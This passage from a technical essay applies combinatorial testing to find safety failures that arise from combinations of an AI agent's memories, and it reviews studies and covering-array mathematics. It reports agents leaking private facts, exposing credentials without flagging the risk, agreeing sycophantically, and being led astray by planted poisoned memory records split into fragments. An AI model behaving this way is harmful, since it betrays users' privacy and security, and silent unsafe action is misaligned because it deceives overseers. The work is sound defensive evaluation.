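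When instructions put more weight on privacy, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of the information that a task required. Goel and colleagues found that rules limiting what a memory system may recall likewise reduced inappropriate disclosures but made the agent less helpful. They also found that memory systems with strong performance scores could do poorly on privacy and security, so testing how well an agent remembers is not enough to show that it is safe.

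Leaving out memories one at a time would not work well with these fictional people. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the memories make sense only together. One profile gives the user's name, and a later memory about his girlfriend calls him only "he", so a reader can't tell who "he" is without the earlier memory. Removing one memory in a test can therefore change the meaning of another, and a failure may disappear because the text has become unclear.

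That paper instead uses *PersistBench* (2026), whose memories are easier to separate. According to Yang and colleagues, the benchmark covers facts that leak from one area of a user's life into another, and sycophancy, where memories of a user's views lead the model to agree too readily. It also includes requests where using memories helps, so a model can't do well just by ignoring them. The benchmark supplies finished memories, so it doesn't test how an agent would save or merge them.

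### More memory and more failures

Counting an agent's failures over time can be a misleading way to test whether a growing memory makes it less safe, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues show. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 real emails from an employee of Enron, an energy company then heading for collapse. The assistant's violations increased as it worked through the emails, but so did those of a version with no memory. The emails themselves had become more numerous and more sensitive.

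They therefore developed a test that separates the two effects. It uses probes, which are fixed requests that stay the same while the memory changes:

1. Start with an empty memory and let the agent process the first 200 emails, then the first 400, and so on.
2. Save a snapshot of the memory at each of these points.
3. Give the agent the same 40 probes with each snapshot, without letting it save anything from them.
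4. Run every probe again with no memories at all. This is the no-memory baseline.

Another language model judges whether each answer is unsafe. The test counts a violation as caused by memory only if the answer is unsafe with the memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content appears in the retrieved memories.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied the test to eight memory designs, using the Enron emails and two sets of about 4,000 invented emails each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the invented emails, designs that search widely through old memories reached violation rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, meaning that memory caused a violation in 12 to 20 of the 40 probes. A design that retrieves only the most recent memories mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long the history was. Rates were lower on the Enron emails but also tended to rise as the history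 grew.

The rates are probably too high, for two reasons. First, Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose probes that had already led to a violation in a trial run with at least one of the designs. Randomly selected requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Second, the judge flagged too many violations. When a person checked 855 pairs of answers, only half of the violations that the judge had attributed to memory were real. For the registrar emails, only 29% were, so a measured rate of 0.4 there might mean a true rate closer to 0.12.

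The judge's mistakes would not explain the upward trend if they were equally common at every memory size. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that they are, because they come from how the judge reasons. This is plausible for many of the mistakes, such as objections to normal office procedures. But in some cases the judge claimed that an answer contained details from the retrieved memories when it did not. This mistake might be more common with a larger store, because the judge would have more details to confuse. The audit doesn't give separate error rates for short and long histories.

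To check whether the order of the emails also mattered, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled them, first in blocks of 50 and then individually, and repeated the test. Violations still generally increased with the length of the history. For most systems, the content of the memory mattered more than the order of the emails, but one design that organizes memories as a tree had far fewer violations when the emails were shuffled individually.

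A separate experiment used agents that can work with files and run commands. Each of 20 probes involved a routine developer task, and the agent's memory contained a note describing a way to do it that could expose credentials. Al-Tawaha and colleagues left this note unchanged and added 0 to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless notes about other development work. They had placed unique strings in the credential files so that a program could detect any leak without a judge.

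Violations increased with the amount of memory in all seven tested combinations of a language model and an agent platform. The increase was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's violation rate leveled off at 0.10 on one platform but reached 0.30 on the other. With 20 probes, that is a difference of only four failures, so the exact figures are uncertain. The agents never pointed out that their actions were unsafe.

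Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory may weaken safety instructions, but also that the many notes about services and settings may make access to credentials seem normal. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because adding notes increased both the length of the memory and the amount of such language. Repeating it with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would help. If violations still increased, the amount of memory would be the more likely cause, in which case the failure would not depend on any small set of memories.

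Adding memories can make an agent's harmful answers less frequent. When Gao and colleagues increased the history in their poisoning test from 50 to 500 records, the rate of harmful answers fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model and memory system. The agent still retrieved only a few records per request, so unrelated records could take the place of the planted ones. They also displaced useful records, and the agents' accuracy on normal tasks fell by 1 to 8 percentage points.

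The effect was especially large for fragments in one setup, which used GPT-5 and a search based only on meaning. The rate for multi-record cases fell from 38.0% to 8.1%, compared with a fall from 20.8% to 11.8% for single records. An agent needs to retrieve every fragment, so a large store can more easily break up the combination. But when the search also looked for matching words, both rates fell by a little over a third.

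The two studies are compatible because they added different things. In the office tests, each new batch of emails could bring in more facts that the assistant might misuse. Gao and colleagues kept the number of planted records the same and added unrelated ones. The agents with file access read their memory files directly, so no retrieval step could leave out the risky note. Whether a larger store is more dangerous therefore depends on what it contains and how the agent reads it.

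### The number of memories behind a failure

None of these studies varies the memories systematically enough to show how many memories it takes to cause a failure. Al-Tawaha and colleagues add 200 emails at a time. If a probe is safe with 400 emails and unsafe with 600, the cause could be any one of the new emails, several of them together, or a new one combined with an old one. Mireshghallah and colleagues add groups of sensitive attributes, which leaves the same uncertainty. Goel and colleagues compare different memory systems on the same benchmarks, so they vary the memory system rather than the memories in it.

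Gao and colleagues come closer by removing fragments individually and together. But they start from a context that already produces the failure and look only at the planted records, so they can't find a harmful combination among the ordinary memories or tell whether a harmless memory elsewhere in the store would have prevented the failure.

The cases from Yang and colleagues would be a good place to start because they already divide a sensitive fact into a few sessions. The validators confirmed that the full history is enough for a disclosure and that a single session never is. For a case with four sessions, six pairs and four groups of three remain to be tested. Running the agent three times on each of these ten combinations, the same number of attempts as in the original experiment, would take 30 runs per case and show whether two or three sessions can be enough.

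## Whether failures of AI systems also depend on few factors

If two or three memories are usually enough to make an agent fail, a covering array of low strength will contain most of the harmful combinations. Most software failures need only a few conditions, but the evidence for this comes from programs in which people wrote the conditions explicitly. In the example with pressure and volume, the faulty code runs whenever two comparisons are true, regardless of the other inputs. A language model instead calculates its answer from everything in its context, and each word can shift the result a little.

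A model might give an unsafe answer once the small effects of many memories add up to some limit. If each memory adds one point and the limit is ten, the failure requires at least ten memories, even though no memory changes the effect of another.

Another difference is that nobody can fully specify what a learned component should do, as Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) point out in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. They describe a system that captions pictures using three models: one detects objects, one writes possible sentences and one picks the best. For a picture of a teddy bear, the caption wrongly mentioned a computer. When researchers corrected the list of detected objects by hand, the caption got worse and described a person who was not on the list. An agent with memory also chains learned steps when a model writes the summaries it later reads, so correcting one memory could have similar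 side effects.

### Predicting combined changes from pairs

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applied *t*-way coverage to the training and test data of machine learning models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reordered the answer options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On four sets of questions, six reorderings exposed 78% to 100% as many inconsistent answers as all 23 did.

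Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) asked more directly in *TESTIFAI* whether results on small combinations explain results on larger ones. Their tool, TestifAI, tests classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It changes the inputs in several ways at once, for example by blurring an image, scaling it and altering its contrast. Each change has a severity from 0 (no change) to 5, so three changes have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings. One of these leaves the input alone, 15 change it in one way, 75 in two ways and 125 in all three. A setting's score is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. TestifAI runs the 91 settings that change the input in at most two ways and predicts the scores for the other 125.

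The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently, in which case their scores multiply. If three changes have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 separately, the first two together should score 0.72 and all three 0.504. TestifAI can check this assumption on the pairs it has run:

χ² = Σ (measured − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted) / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of inputs per test, and the divisor is the variation expected from chance. A pair that scores 0.68 instead of 0.72 on 1,000 inputs adds 7.9 to the sum, while chance alone adds about 1 per pair. If the changes were independent, the total for 75 pairs would exceed 96 only about 5% of the time.

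Multiplying the scores for two separate changes counts the model's ordinary mistakes twice. One of the tested models was right on 82.2% of unchanged images. If two changes had no effect, the model would score 0.822 with either or both, but the product would be 0.68. Dividing the product by the score without changes corrects this. Predictions for an agent that sometimes fails without any memories would need the same correction.

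Even if every pair of changes passes the check, three changes together may behave differently. Arif and colleagues consider this unlikely in realistic cases, which is plausible for blur and contrast but less so for memories that each supply part of what is revealed. In the example of the letter that reveals the counseling, the clinic and the date, each store could be scored by the share of letters that do not reveal all three. A store with only one or two of these memories scores 1, so the product for all three is also 1, but the true score could be 0.

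When changes affect one another, TestifAI uses a random forest, which combines the estimates of 100 decision trees. Each tree divides the settings with rules such as "blur above 2". TestifAI trains the forest on the individual results from the first 91 settings. Each result records the setting and whether the model classified the input correctly.

Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one language task, in which a model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. They report an aggregate error of less than 7%, although the error reached 0.109 on one task in the region where all three changes were at severity 3 or more. Over 90% of the predictions for single settings were within 0.1 of the measured score, but the forest was trained on 91 of those settings. If all the larger errors were among the 125 new settings, up to one in six predictions for the new settings would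 be off by more than 0.1.

Skipping the 125 settings saves 58% of the model runs. Stopping each test once its score had settled raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks, but saved nothing more on the language task. With four changes, only 171 of the 1,296 settings involve two changes or fewer. Forests trained only on these settings predicted the rest about as well as in the three-change case, and better than forests trained on the same number of randomly chosen settings. For these classifiers, then, single changes and pairs of changes contain most of the information about larger combinations.

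Agent memory is a harder case because one more memory can turn an agent's answer to a particular request from safe to unsafe, whereas a TestifAI score is an average over at least 1,000 inputs and tends to change gradually. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions can be wrong when three changes together have an effect that tests of pairs do not reveal, and they suggest running some tests with three changes if a tester suspects this. *TESTNAV* (2026) uses a guided search over the combinations in the same kind of test space.

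### Interactions among the parts of a prompt

Removing parts of a language model's input is closer to removing memories. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, replace some of the words or sentences with a placeholder and record a score, such as how likely the model still is to give its original answer. They repeat this with many selections and write the score as a sum over sets of parts:

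*f*(*m*) = Σ *F*(*S*) × (−1)^(number of parts in *S* that *m* keeps)

Here *m* is the selection of parts that stay, *S* is any set of parts, and *F*(*S*) is the strength of the interaction among them. The order of the interaction is the number of parts in *S*.

If the score is 1 when the booking code and the directory entry are both present and 0 otherwise, the sum has four terms: 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each memory and 1/4 for the pair. The terms for the single memories aren't zero, even though neither memory does harm alone, because each is an average over tests with and without the other memory.

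A hundred parts have 2^100 possible terms, far too many to calculate one by one. SPEX relies on only a few of them being large:

1. It picks 256 selections in a pattern that gathers all the terms into 256 sums. Because large terms are rare, many of these sums contain only one.
2. It repeats this with shifted selections. Each shift flips the sign of a large term or leaves it alone, depending on which parts the term involves. The resulting pattern of signs identifies the parts, and SPEX reads it with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals.
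3. It subtracts the terms it has found, which can leave a single large term in other sums, and repeats the search.

At the largest setting that Kang and colleagues used, an input with 93 to 215 parts takes 31,488 model runs. They then checked how well the terms predicted the score for 10,000 random selections. The table gives the share of the variation explained, with the best method that ignores interactions for comparison:

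| Task | Length of input | Single effects only | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Judging film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The questions about articles are the closest to agent memory, because answering them requires combining facts from different documents. For short inputs, including interactions more than doubles the share of variation explained. For the longest inputs, over a third of the variation remains unexplained, and this remainder could come from many weak interactions or from a few that involve many sentences.

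In one input with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. In 92.1% of its answers, the model still responded as if it had to pull the lever. SPEX linked the mistake to an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". A second model was wrong about as often, but different words caused its errors, so a combination that is harmful in one model may be harmless in another.

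Kang and colleagues report that most interactions involved fewer than five parts. But they had set the decoding step to handle about five, so it would probably have missed much larger ones. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also points out that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) cuts the number of model runs about tenfold. It scores random selections, fits decision trees to the scores and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones. Dropping one part from a strong interaction left a set that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The 80% and 200-term figures come from DistilBERT and CLIP, which are much smaller than the models that run agents.

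The counting method explains some of this pattern. The failure needs both the booking code and the directory entry, yet each memory also gets its own term, as large as the pair's. ProxySPEX did poorly on an artificial example with ten five-part interactions and no smaller ones. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents a successor that reads interactions directly from the trees, which avoids a computationally intensive conversion step.

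Other work confirms that few interactions are strong, but not that the strong ones all involve few factors. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero in several language models. Qin, Wang and colleagues studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), using questions short enough to test every selection of words. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the models' outputs, but that is still about 490 to 820 interactions for a question with 13 words.

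Some of the strong interactions involved more than two thirds of the words, which would be at least nine out of 13. These interactions also changed the most when Qin, Wang and colleagues altered details of the prompt, such as capital letters. Some of them may be noise. Calculating an interaction of nine words this way requires adding and subtracting 512 model outputs, and Kang and colleagues warn that the method can amplify small random variations.

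Low-order interactions also don't guarantee that a failure needs few conditions. If ten memories each add one point to a score and the system fails at ten points, the memories don't interact in the score, yet the failure needs all ten. These methods can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one selection out of a million barely affects average accuracy, so a method can explain nearly all of a model's ordinary behavior without detecting it.

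### When the amount of memory is the cause

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations rose with the total amount of memory, and the rise may not come from any small combination of memories. A covering array can still catch such a failure. Suppose an agent exposes credentials whenever it has any 30 or more of a hundred memories. The failure needs 30 conditions, far beyond the strength of any practical array. But the ten-row table for all pairs of a hundred memories has a row with every memory present, which triggers the failure.

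The full row works because extra memories never prevent this failure. Half-full rows may not hold enough memories:

| Memories needed (any of the 100) | Chance that a random half-full row has enough |
|---|---|
| 30 | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 2.8% |
| 70 | 0.004% |

An array built another way may have no full row, so it makes sense to add one. It costs a single test.

The failed test doesn't show that volume is the cause. If the tester removes one or two memories from the full store, the agent still fails, and the tester could wrongly conclude that memory isn't involved. Rows of different sizes help distinguish the explanations. If volume is the cause, the failure should begin at about the same number of memories, whichever memories the rows contain. If a pair of memories is the cause, about a quarter of random half-full rows will contain it and fail, while other rows of the same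 size pass.

A table with a hundred memories also can't show an effect that begins when the store holds 5,000. To test for that effect, the tester has to keep thousands of other memories in the store during every test.

### Two memories present and twenty absent

Failures that depend on missing memories are harder to find. Suppose the booking code and the directory entry lead to the indiscreet letter unless the agent also has a note asking for discretion. Suppose also that the user has left 20 such notes over several months, and any one of them prevents the failure. The failure then depends on 22 conditions, because the two memories must be present and all 20 notes must be absent.

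In a random half-full row, each condition holds with probability 1/2, so all 22 hold with probability 2^−22, or about one in 4.2 million. At ten seconds a test, finding the failure would take 16 months on average. The full row doesn't trigger the failure, which requires at least one note to be absent. A strength-six array for a hundred memories needs at most 1,391 rows, and that many random half-full rows would have about a one in 3,000 chance of triggering the failure.

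Emptier rows do much better. If each memory is present with probability *p*, a row meets all the conditions with probability *p*² × (1 − *p*)^20. For a store of a hundred memories, this gives:

| Average number of memories in a row | Chance per row |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 25 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 814 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,700 |

The best average is about nine memories per row, which makes the failure over 5,000 times as likely to appear as in half-full rows. The tester could also run 4,950 tests, each with only a different pair of memories in the store, and one of them would be certain to meet the conditions. But these tests would miss effects that depend on having many memories stored, so a test plan needs both nearly empty and full stores.

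The number of conditions also depends on how the tester describes the store. If the 20 notes all do the same job, a single factor can record whether the store has any of them, and the failure then needs three conditions. This works only if the notes are interchangeable. They would not be if, for example, one applied to all messages and another only to email.

The number of conditions can also be much smaller when counted in the retrieved context than in the store. An agent that reads five entries per task might retrieve the code, the directory entry and three unrelated memories, but none of the 20 notes. It would then write the indiscreet letter even if all 20 notes were in the store.

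### Measuring the number for agent memory

The evidence so far gives a minimum for *t* but no maximum. In the cases from Yang and colleagues, no single session revealed the sensitive fact, so some memory failures need at least two memories. If the request varies as well, that makes at least three conditions. The work on classifiers and prompts gives some reason to expect that small combinations explain many failures, but it doesn't justify assuming that the limit of six found in ordinary software also holds for agent memories.

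For now, a reasonable choice is to cover all combinations of three factors, with the request as one of them, and to add one test with every memory and some tests with very few. Finding failures that need four or more specific conditions would still depend largely on chance.

Finding a better value for *t* would take something like the software failure records, but with controlled tests instead of bug reports. An experiment could work like this:

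1. Let agents do ordinary tasks and save memories as usual. Choose the probes before looking at any results, so that the sample doesn't favor memories known to interact.
2. For each probe, take the ten memories that the agent's retrieval step ranks highest. Put every possible selection of them directly into the context, which makes 1,024 selections. Run each one three times and count it as a failure if at least two answers are unsafe.
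3. For each failure, find the smallest set of conditions that guarantees it, meaning that every selection that meets them also fails. The size of this set is the failure-triggering number.
4. Work out what share of the failures need one condition, at most two, at most three and so on, as NIST did for software.

It would also help to record how many memories must be absent for each failure to occur, because testing for failures that depend on many absences calls for rows with fewer memories.

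The final count should be of different causes, not failed selections, because counting selections would make simple causes look far more common than they are. A cause with two conditions makes 256 of the 1,024 selections fail, while a cause with ten makes only one fail.

Drawing the ten memories at random would create a similar bias. Ten memories drawn from a hundred include a given pair once in 110 draws, but a given group of three only once in about 1,350. Taking the highest-ranked memories avoids this bias, but leaves out any low-ranked memories that affect the answer.

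Twenty probes would take 61,440 runs, which may still not produce enough failures. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of failures need more than four conditions would require about 300 separate failures, all needing four or fewer.

A test with only ten memories also can't reveal a failure that depends on more than ten. A second part of the experiment could use a hundred memories, in rows that hold about 2, 9, 50 or all 100 of them. Researchers could fit a prediction model to the rows with at most two memories, much as TestifAI does, and compare its predictions with the results for fuller rows. More failures than predicted would suggest that larger combinations of memories or the amount of text cause failures, and fewer would suggest that some memories prevent them. Replacing some of the memories with unrelated text of the same length would help to show whether the amount of text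 or its content is responsible.

Finally, the researchers should repeat some of the tests with the agent's retrieval step switched on. Placing memories directly in the context shows how the model responds to them, but in use the agent also selects which memories to retrieve.

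## Describing an agent's memory as factors and values

In that experiment, each factor is a single memory, which is either in the context or not. A tester could also use kinds of memory as factors, such as health facts or permissions, and vary which version of each the agent has. This choice determines which combinations a covering array is guaranteed to contain. It also greatly affects the number of tests, because an agent reads only a few of its memories at a time.

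### Single memories or kinds of memory

In a yes/no model, each memory in the store is a factor with two values, present and absent. The tester can copy the list of factors from the store.

In a model based on kinds of memory, the factors might be a health fact, a permission and a past workflow (a record of how the agent did an earlier task). Each factor has four values: absent, current, outdated and belonging to someone else. The tester picks or writes a memory for each value except absent.

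Outdated facts and other people's facts should have their own values because agents often confuse them with the right ones. Zhu, Ro and colleagues measured this in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), using simulated histories of 50 sessions. As similar facts about other people and projects piled up, an agent that searched the raw conversations increasingly answered with one of those facts instead, and it rarely admitted that it didn't know. With MemoryOS, a memory system that tends to keep old versions of a fact, GPT-6 Luna gave outdated answers for 85% of the facts that had changed. When the model managed its own notes, it did so for 6%. These were wrong answers to direct questions, not unsafe actions, but an agent that acts on a withdrawn permission is also relying on an outdated fact.

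The two models detect different failures, even if every memory fits in the context and the array has strength two:

| Cause of the failure | Yes/no model | Model based on kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two particular memories of different kinds | covered | covered only if the tester picked those two as examples |
| Two memories of the same kind | covered | never in the same test |
| An outdated permission and a health fact | covered if the store has both | covered |
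| Another person's diagnosis and a past workflow | covered if the store has both | covered |
| The old and new versions of one fact | covered if the store has both | needs an extra value |

In the counseling example, a tester could reasonably file both the booking code and the directory entry under health. Each kind of memory has only one value per test, so no test would contain both notes, whatever the strength of the array. Separate factors for reference codes and public records would solve this, but the tester would have to think of them first.

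A memory that holds both the old and new versions of a fact is easier to handle, because the tester can add a fifth value, "current and outdated together". This case is common in a store that keeps every version.

How finely the tester divides the factors also affects how many tests are needed and which combinations they cover. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, points this out for changes to the picture and the question. Suppose there are four types of change to each, at three levels of severity. If "picture change" and "question change" are two factors with 12 values each, covering all pairs takes 144 tests. If type and severity are separate factors, 16 tests are enough, but they no longer combine every picture change with every question change.

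The same applies to memories. If each kind of memory is a single factor, an array of strength two must include someone else's health fact together with an outdated permission. Suppose the tester instead splits each kind into two factors, whose fact it is and whether it is current. A combination such as someone else's current health fact and the user's own outdated permission then involves four factors, so only an array of strength four is certain to include it.

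### Counting what the agent retrieves

A memory in the store tests nothing unless the agent retrieves it. Suppose a tester runs the four tests from the counseling example, and in test 2 the agent retrieves the booking code but not the directory entry:

| Test | In the store | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | booking code, directory entry | booking code |
| 3 | date, directory entry | date, directory entry |
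| 4 | date, booking code | date, booking code |

The stores cover all 12 settings of pairs, but the retrieved contexts cover only 10. One of the two missing settings is the harmful one, the booking code with the directory entry. Test 2 passes because the agent never reads the two notes together.

Gaps like this are probably common. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, invented 50 users with 31 hidden facts each and simulated their conversations with agents that had different memory systems. A language model then tried to reconstruct each fact, either from the whole store or from the five entries that a search returned. The table counts only facts that had come up in the conversations:

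| Memory system | Reconstructed from the whole store | Reconstructed from five entries |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 66% | 57% |
| Every message stored in full | 67% | 51% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 66% | 48% |

If each fact reaches the model half the time and facts are retrieved independently, two facts reach it together in a quarter of the tests, and three reach it together in an eighth. The true figures could be lower, because Ma and colleagues searched for each fact separately, whereas an agent has to fit them all into one context. They could be higher for facts about the same subject.

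The tester should therefore record which entries the agent retrieves in each run and calculate coverage from those. A memory that the agent retrieves but doesn't use still counts as tested. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) separates used from unused memories by having a judge model rate whether each retrieved entry is relevant, and by comparing the answer with one given without memories.

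Coverage also depends on how the tester words the request. Zhu and colleagues found that agents used the right memory less often when a task required it implicitly, as in drafting an email to "my gym", than when asked for the fact directly. In systems that search a memory store, most of this drop came from retrieval. Tests that use direct questions may therefore bring together memories that ordinary requests would not, and vice versa.

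If a pair never appears in any context, the tester can reword the request or remove memories that rank above it. Some pairs may never appear for any realistic request, and these don't need a test as long as the retrieval step stays the same.

### Where to put the memories

A tester can set the memories at three points, each of which tests a different part of the system:

| What the tester does | Saving and summarizing | Retrieval | The model's answer |
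|---|---|---|---|
| Replays the original conversations | tested | tested | tested |
| Writes entries into the store | skipped | tested | tested |
| Places memories directly in the context | skipped | skipped | tested |

Comparing results from different points shows where a problem arises. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) defines the loss at each stage by subtraction. If *a* is the share of correct answers, then

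retrieval loss = *a*(right stored entries supplied) − *a*(normal use)

saving loss = *a*(original text supplied) − *a*(right stored entries supplied)

answering loss = 1 − *a*(original text supplied)

Systems that search stored passages had accuracies of 0.53 to 0.56, which rose to 0.88 to 0.95 when they were given the right passages, so most of the loss came from retrieval. *EvalMem* (2026) also attributed failures to retrieval more often than to saving or answering, across seven memory systems and three datasets.

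A retrieval error can improve safety by leaving out a note that a harmful answer needs. Partly for this reason, the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested disclosed less than a model with the full conversations. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* found a similar effect on PersistBench. With all memories in the context, models let facts from one area of a user's life into an unrelated answer in 56.2% of cases on average. When a search supplied only memories similar to the request, this fell to 24.4%, but the share of cases in which models failed to use a helpful memory well rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

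If a combination is unsafe in the context but safe in the store, the model would misuse the memories if they appeared together in its context, and only the current retrieval step keeps them apart. A better search or a longer context could remove that protection. Testing only through the store would miss this risk, while testing only in the context would exaggerate how often the failure occurs in use.

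When placing memories directly in the context, the tester should also copy the product's layout. In the same PersistBench experiments, grouping the memories under headings such as "health" and "schedule", without changing the memories themselves, lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's leakage rate from 69% to 55%.

### When only ten memories fit

The ten tests that cover all pairs of a hundred memories hold far more memories than an agent usually retrieves for one task, so most of the combinations in them never reach the model. Ten memories per task is a realistic limit. On a set of questions about long conversations, *EvalMem* found that retrieving more than about ten entries hardly improved the chance of including the right one, and that GPT-4o mini's accuracy peaked at eight to ten.

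Suppose *m* of *n* memories fit. A single test then contains C(*m*, *t*) of the C(*n*, *t*) possible groups of *t* memories, so covering every group takes at least

*N* ≥ C(*n*, *t*) / C(*m*, *t*)

With *n* = 100 and *m* = 10, this gives 4,950 / 45 = 110 tests for pairs and 161,700 / 120 = 1,347.5, rounded up to 1,348, for triples.

The Schönheim bound raises the figure for triples by rounding up at every step:

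1. Take any two memories. There are 98 possible third memories, and a test with these two has room for eight of them. The two must therefore occur together in at least 98 / 8 = 12.25 tests, which means 13.
2. Take any one memory. It forms 99 pairs, each of which needs 13 tests, and a test with this memory contains nine of its pairs. The memory must therefore occur in at least 99 × 13 / 9 = 143 tests.
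3. A hundred memories that each occur 143 times fill 14,300 places. With ten places per test, that takes at least 1,430 tests.

For pairs, the same steps give 110 again. In general, the bound for triples is

*N* ≥ ⌈*n*/*m* · ⌈(*n* − 1)/(*m* − 1) · ⌈(*n* − 2)/(*m* − 2)⌉⌉⌉

A set of tests that meets this requirement is called a covering design. It consists of groups of *m* items, chosen from *n*, such that every set of *t* items occurs together in at least one group. For example, if an agent has five memories and room for three, the four tests ABC, ADE, BDE and CDE cover all ten pairs. Three tests could cover at most nine. *Generalized covering designs and clique coverings* (2010) treats covering designs and covering arrays as cases of a more general structure. A covering array also has to cover combinations in which items are absent, which a covering design does not.

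If there are a hundred memories and each test has room for ten, 130 tests can cover every pair. Suppose the memories are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, so that each has a column number *x* and a row number *y*, both from 1 to 10. The ten columns are ten of the tests. Each of the other tests contains the memories for which *y* equals *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. There are 121 choices of *a* and *b*, but *a* = *b* = 0 gives an empty test, which leaves 120. Two memories in different columns determine *a* and *b*, just as two points determine a line, so every pair occurs in exactly one test. No test has more than ten memories.

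These 130 tests also cover the other settings of each pair. Each memory is in 12 tests, so for any two memories, 11 tests include only the first, 11 include only the second, and 107 include neither. The table is therefore a covering array of strength two, and none of its tests overfills the context.

Covering every pair of memories in 110 tests is impossible. Each pair would have to occur exactly once, in tests of exactly ten memories, which would make the design an affine plane of order ten. Mathematicians ruled out such a plane with a computer search published in 1989. The minimum is therefore between 111 and 130.

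The cost rises steeply as the store grows:

| Memories in the store | Pairs, no limit | Pairs, ten fit | Triples, ten fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | at least 110 | at least 1,430 |
| 200 | 11 | at least 460 | at least 11,060 |
| 1,000 | 14 | at least 11,100 | at least 1,387,500 |

If there is no limit on how many memories can be present in a test, a random test covers a quarter of all pair settings, however many memories there are. With a limit of ten, a test has at most 45 pairs of present memories, while the number of pairs in the store grows with the square of its size. The number of tests needed therefore no longer grows logarithmically with the number of memories.

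The thesis *Covering Arrays with Row Limit* (2012) introduced a related structure in which each row has a limited number of filled cells. Slides of the same title (Francetić, 2014) give its growth rates. The number of rows grows like *k*^*t* for a fixed limit, where *k* is the number of factors, but only logarithmically if the limit rises in proportion to *k*. An agent that always reads a tenth of its store would therefore keep the slow growth that makes covering arrays useful, while an agent that always reads ten entries would not.

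Francetić's structure is useful when each memory has several versions. An empty cell can stand for an absent memory, and a filled cell for one of its versions. If each of a hundred memories has a current and an outdated version, and each test has room for ten memories, covering every pair of versions of different memories takes at least 440 tests. Adding a third version of each memory, one that belongs to someone else, raises the minimum to 990.

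A larger context lowers the bounds quickly. With room for 20 memories instead of ten, the lower bounds for a hundred yes/no memories fall to 30 tests for pairs and 160 for triples. The tester can also vary only the 20 memories that rank highest for a given request. With room for ten, the lower bound for pairs is six tests, fewer than the eight that 20 yes/no factors need even without a context limit. The limit therefore matters little, but the tester learns nothing about lower-ranked memories.

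### Small arrays from kinds of memory

Grouping the memories into kinds makes small arrays possible again. If there are ten kinds and each test includes at most one memory of each kind, every test fits in a context that holds ten memories. The context limit then no longer affects the size of the array, however many memories the store holds.

Sixteen tests can cover all pairs of values for five kinds with four values each. To extend this to ten kinds, the tester can place two copies of the table side by side, which gives each kind a twin that always takes the same value. Twelve more tests cover the pairs in which twins differ. Each gives the first five kinds one value and the other five another, with one test for each ordered pair of different values. The total is 28 tests for all pairs, compared with at least 111 for a hundred yes/no memories. For triples, stopping a random construction early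 and filling the gaps gives at most 367 tests, compared with at least 1,430 for the yes/no memories.

The 28 tests contain at most 28 × 45 = 1,260 of the 4,950 pairs of individual memories. These pairs are a good substitute for the rest only if the agent treats all memories of the same kind and value alike. Testers make the same assumption about equivalence classes in ordinary software, but it is less likely to hold here. The results on CIMemories suggest that some personal facts leak far more often than others, and an agent may well treat a diagnosis and a gym routine differently although both concern health. The tester can reduce this risk by using a different memory each time a value occurs. Each value of each kind occurs seven times in the 28 tests, so the tester can use up to seven different memories for it.

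*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* uses a language model to sort memories into health, identity, social, romantic, personal, education, employment, finance, housing, legal and schedule. These categories could serve as factors for an assistant that mostly stores personal facts. They don't cover permissions or past workflows, so an agent that acts on a user's behalf would need more.

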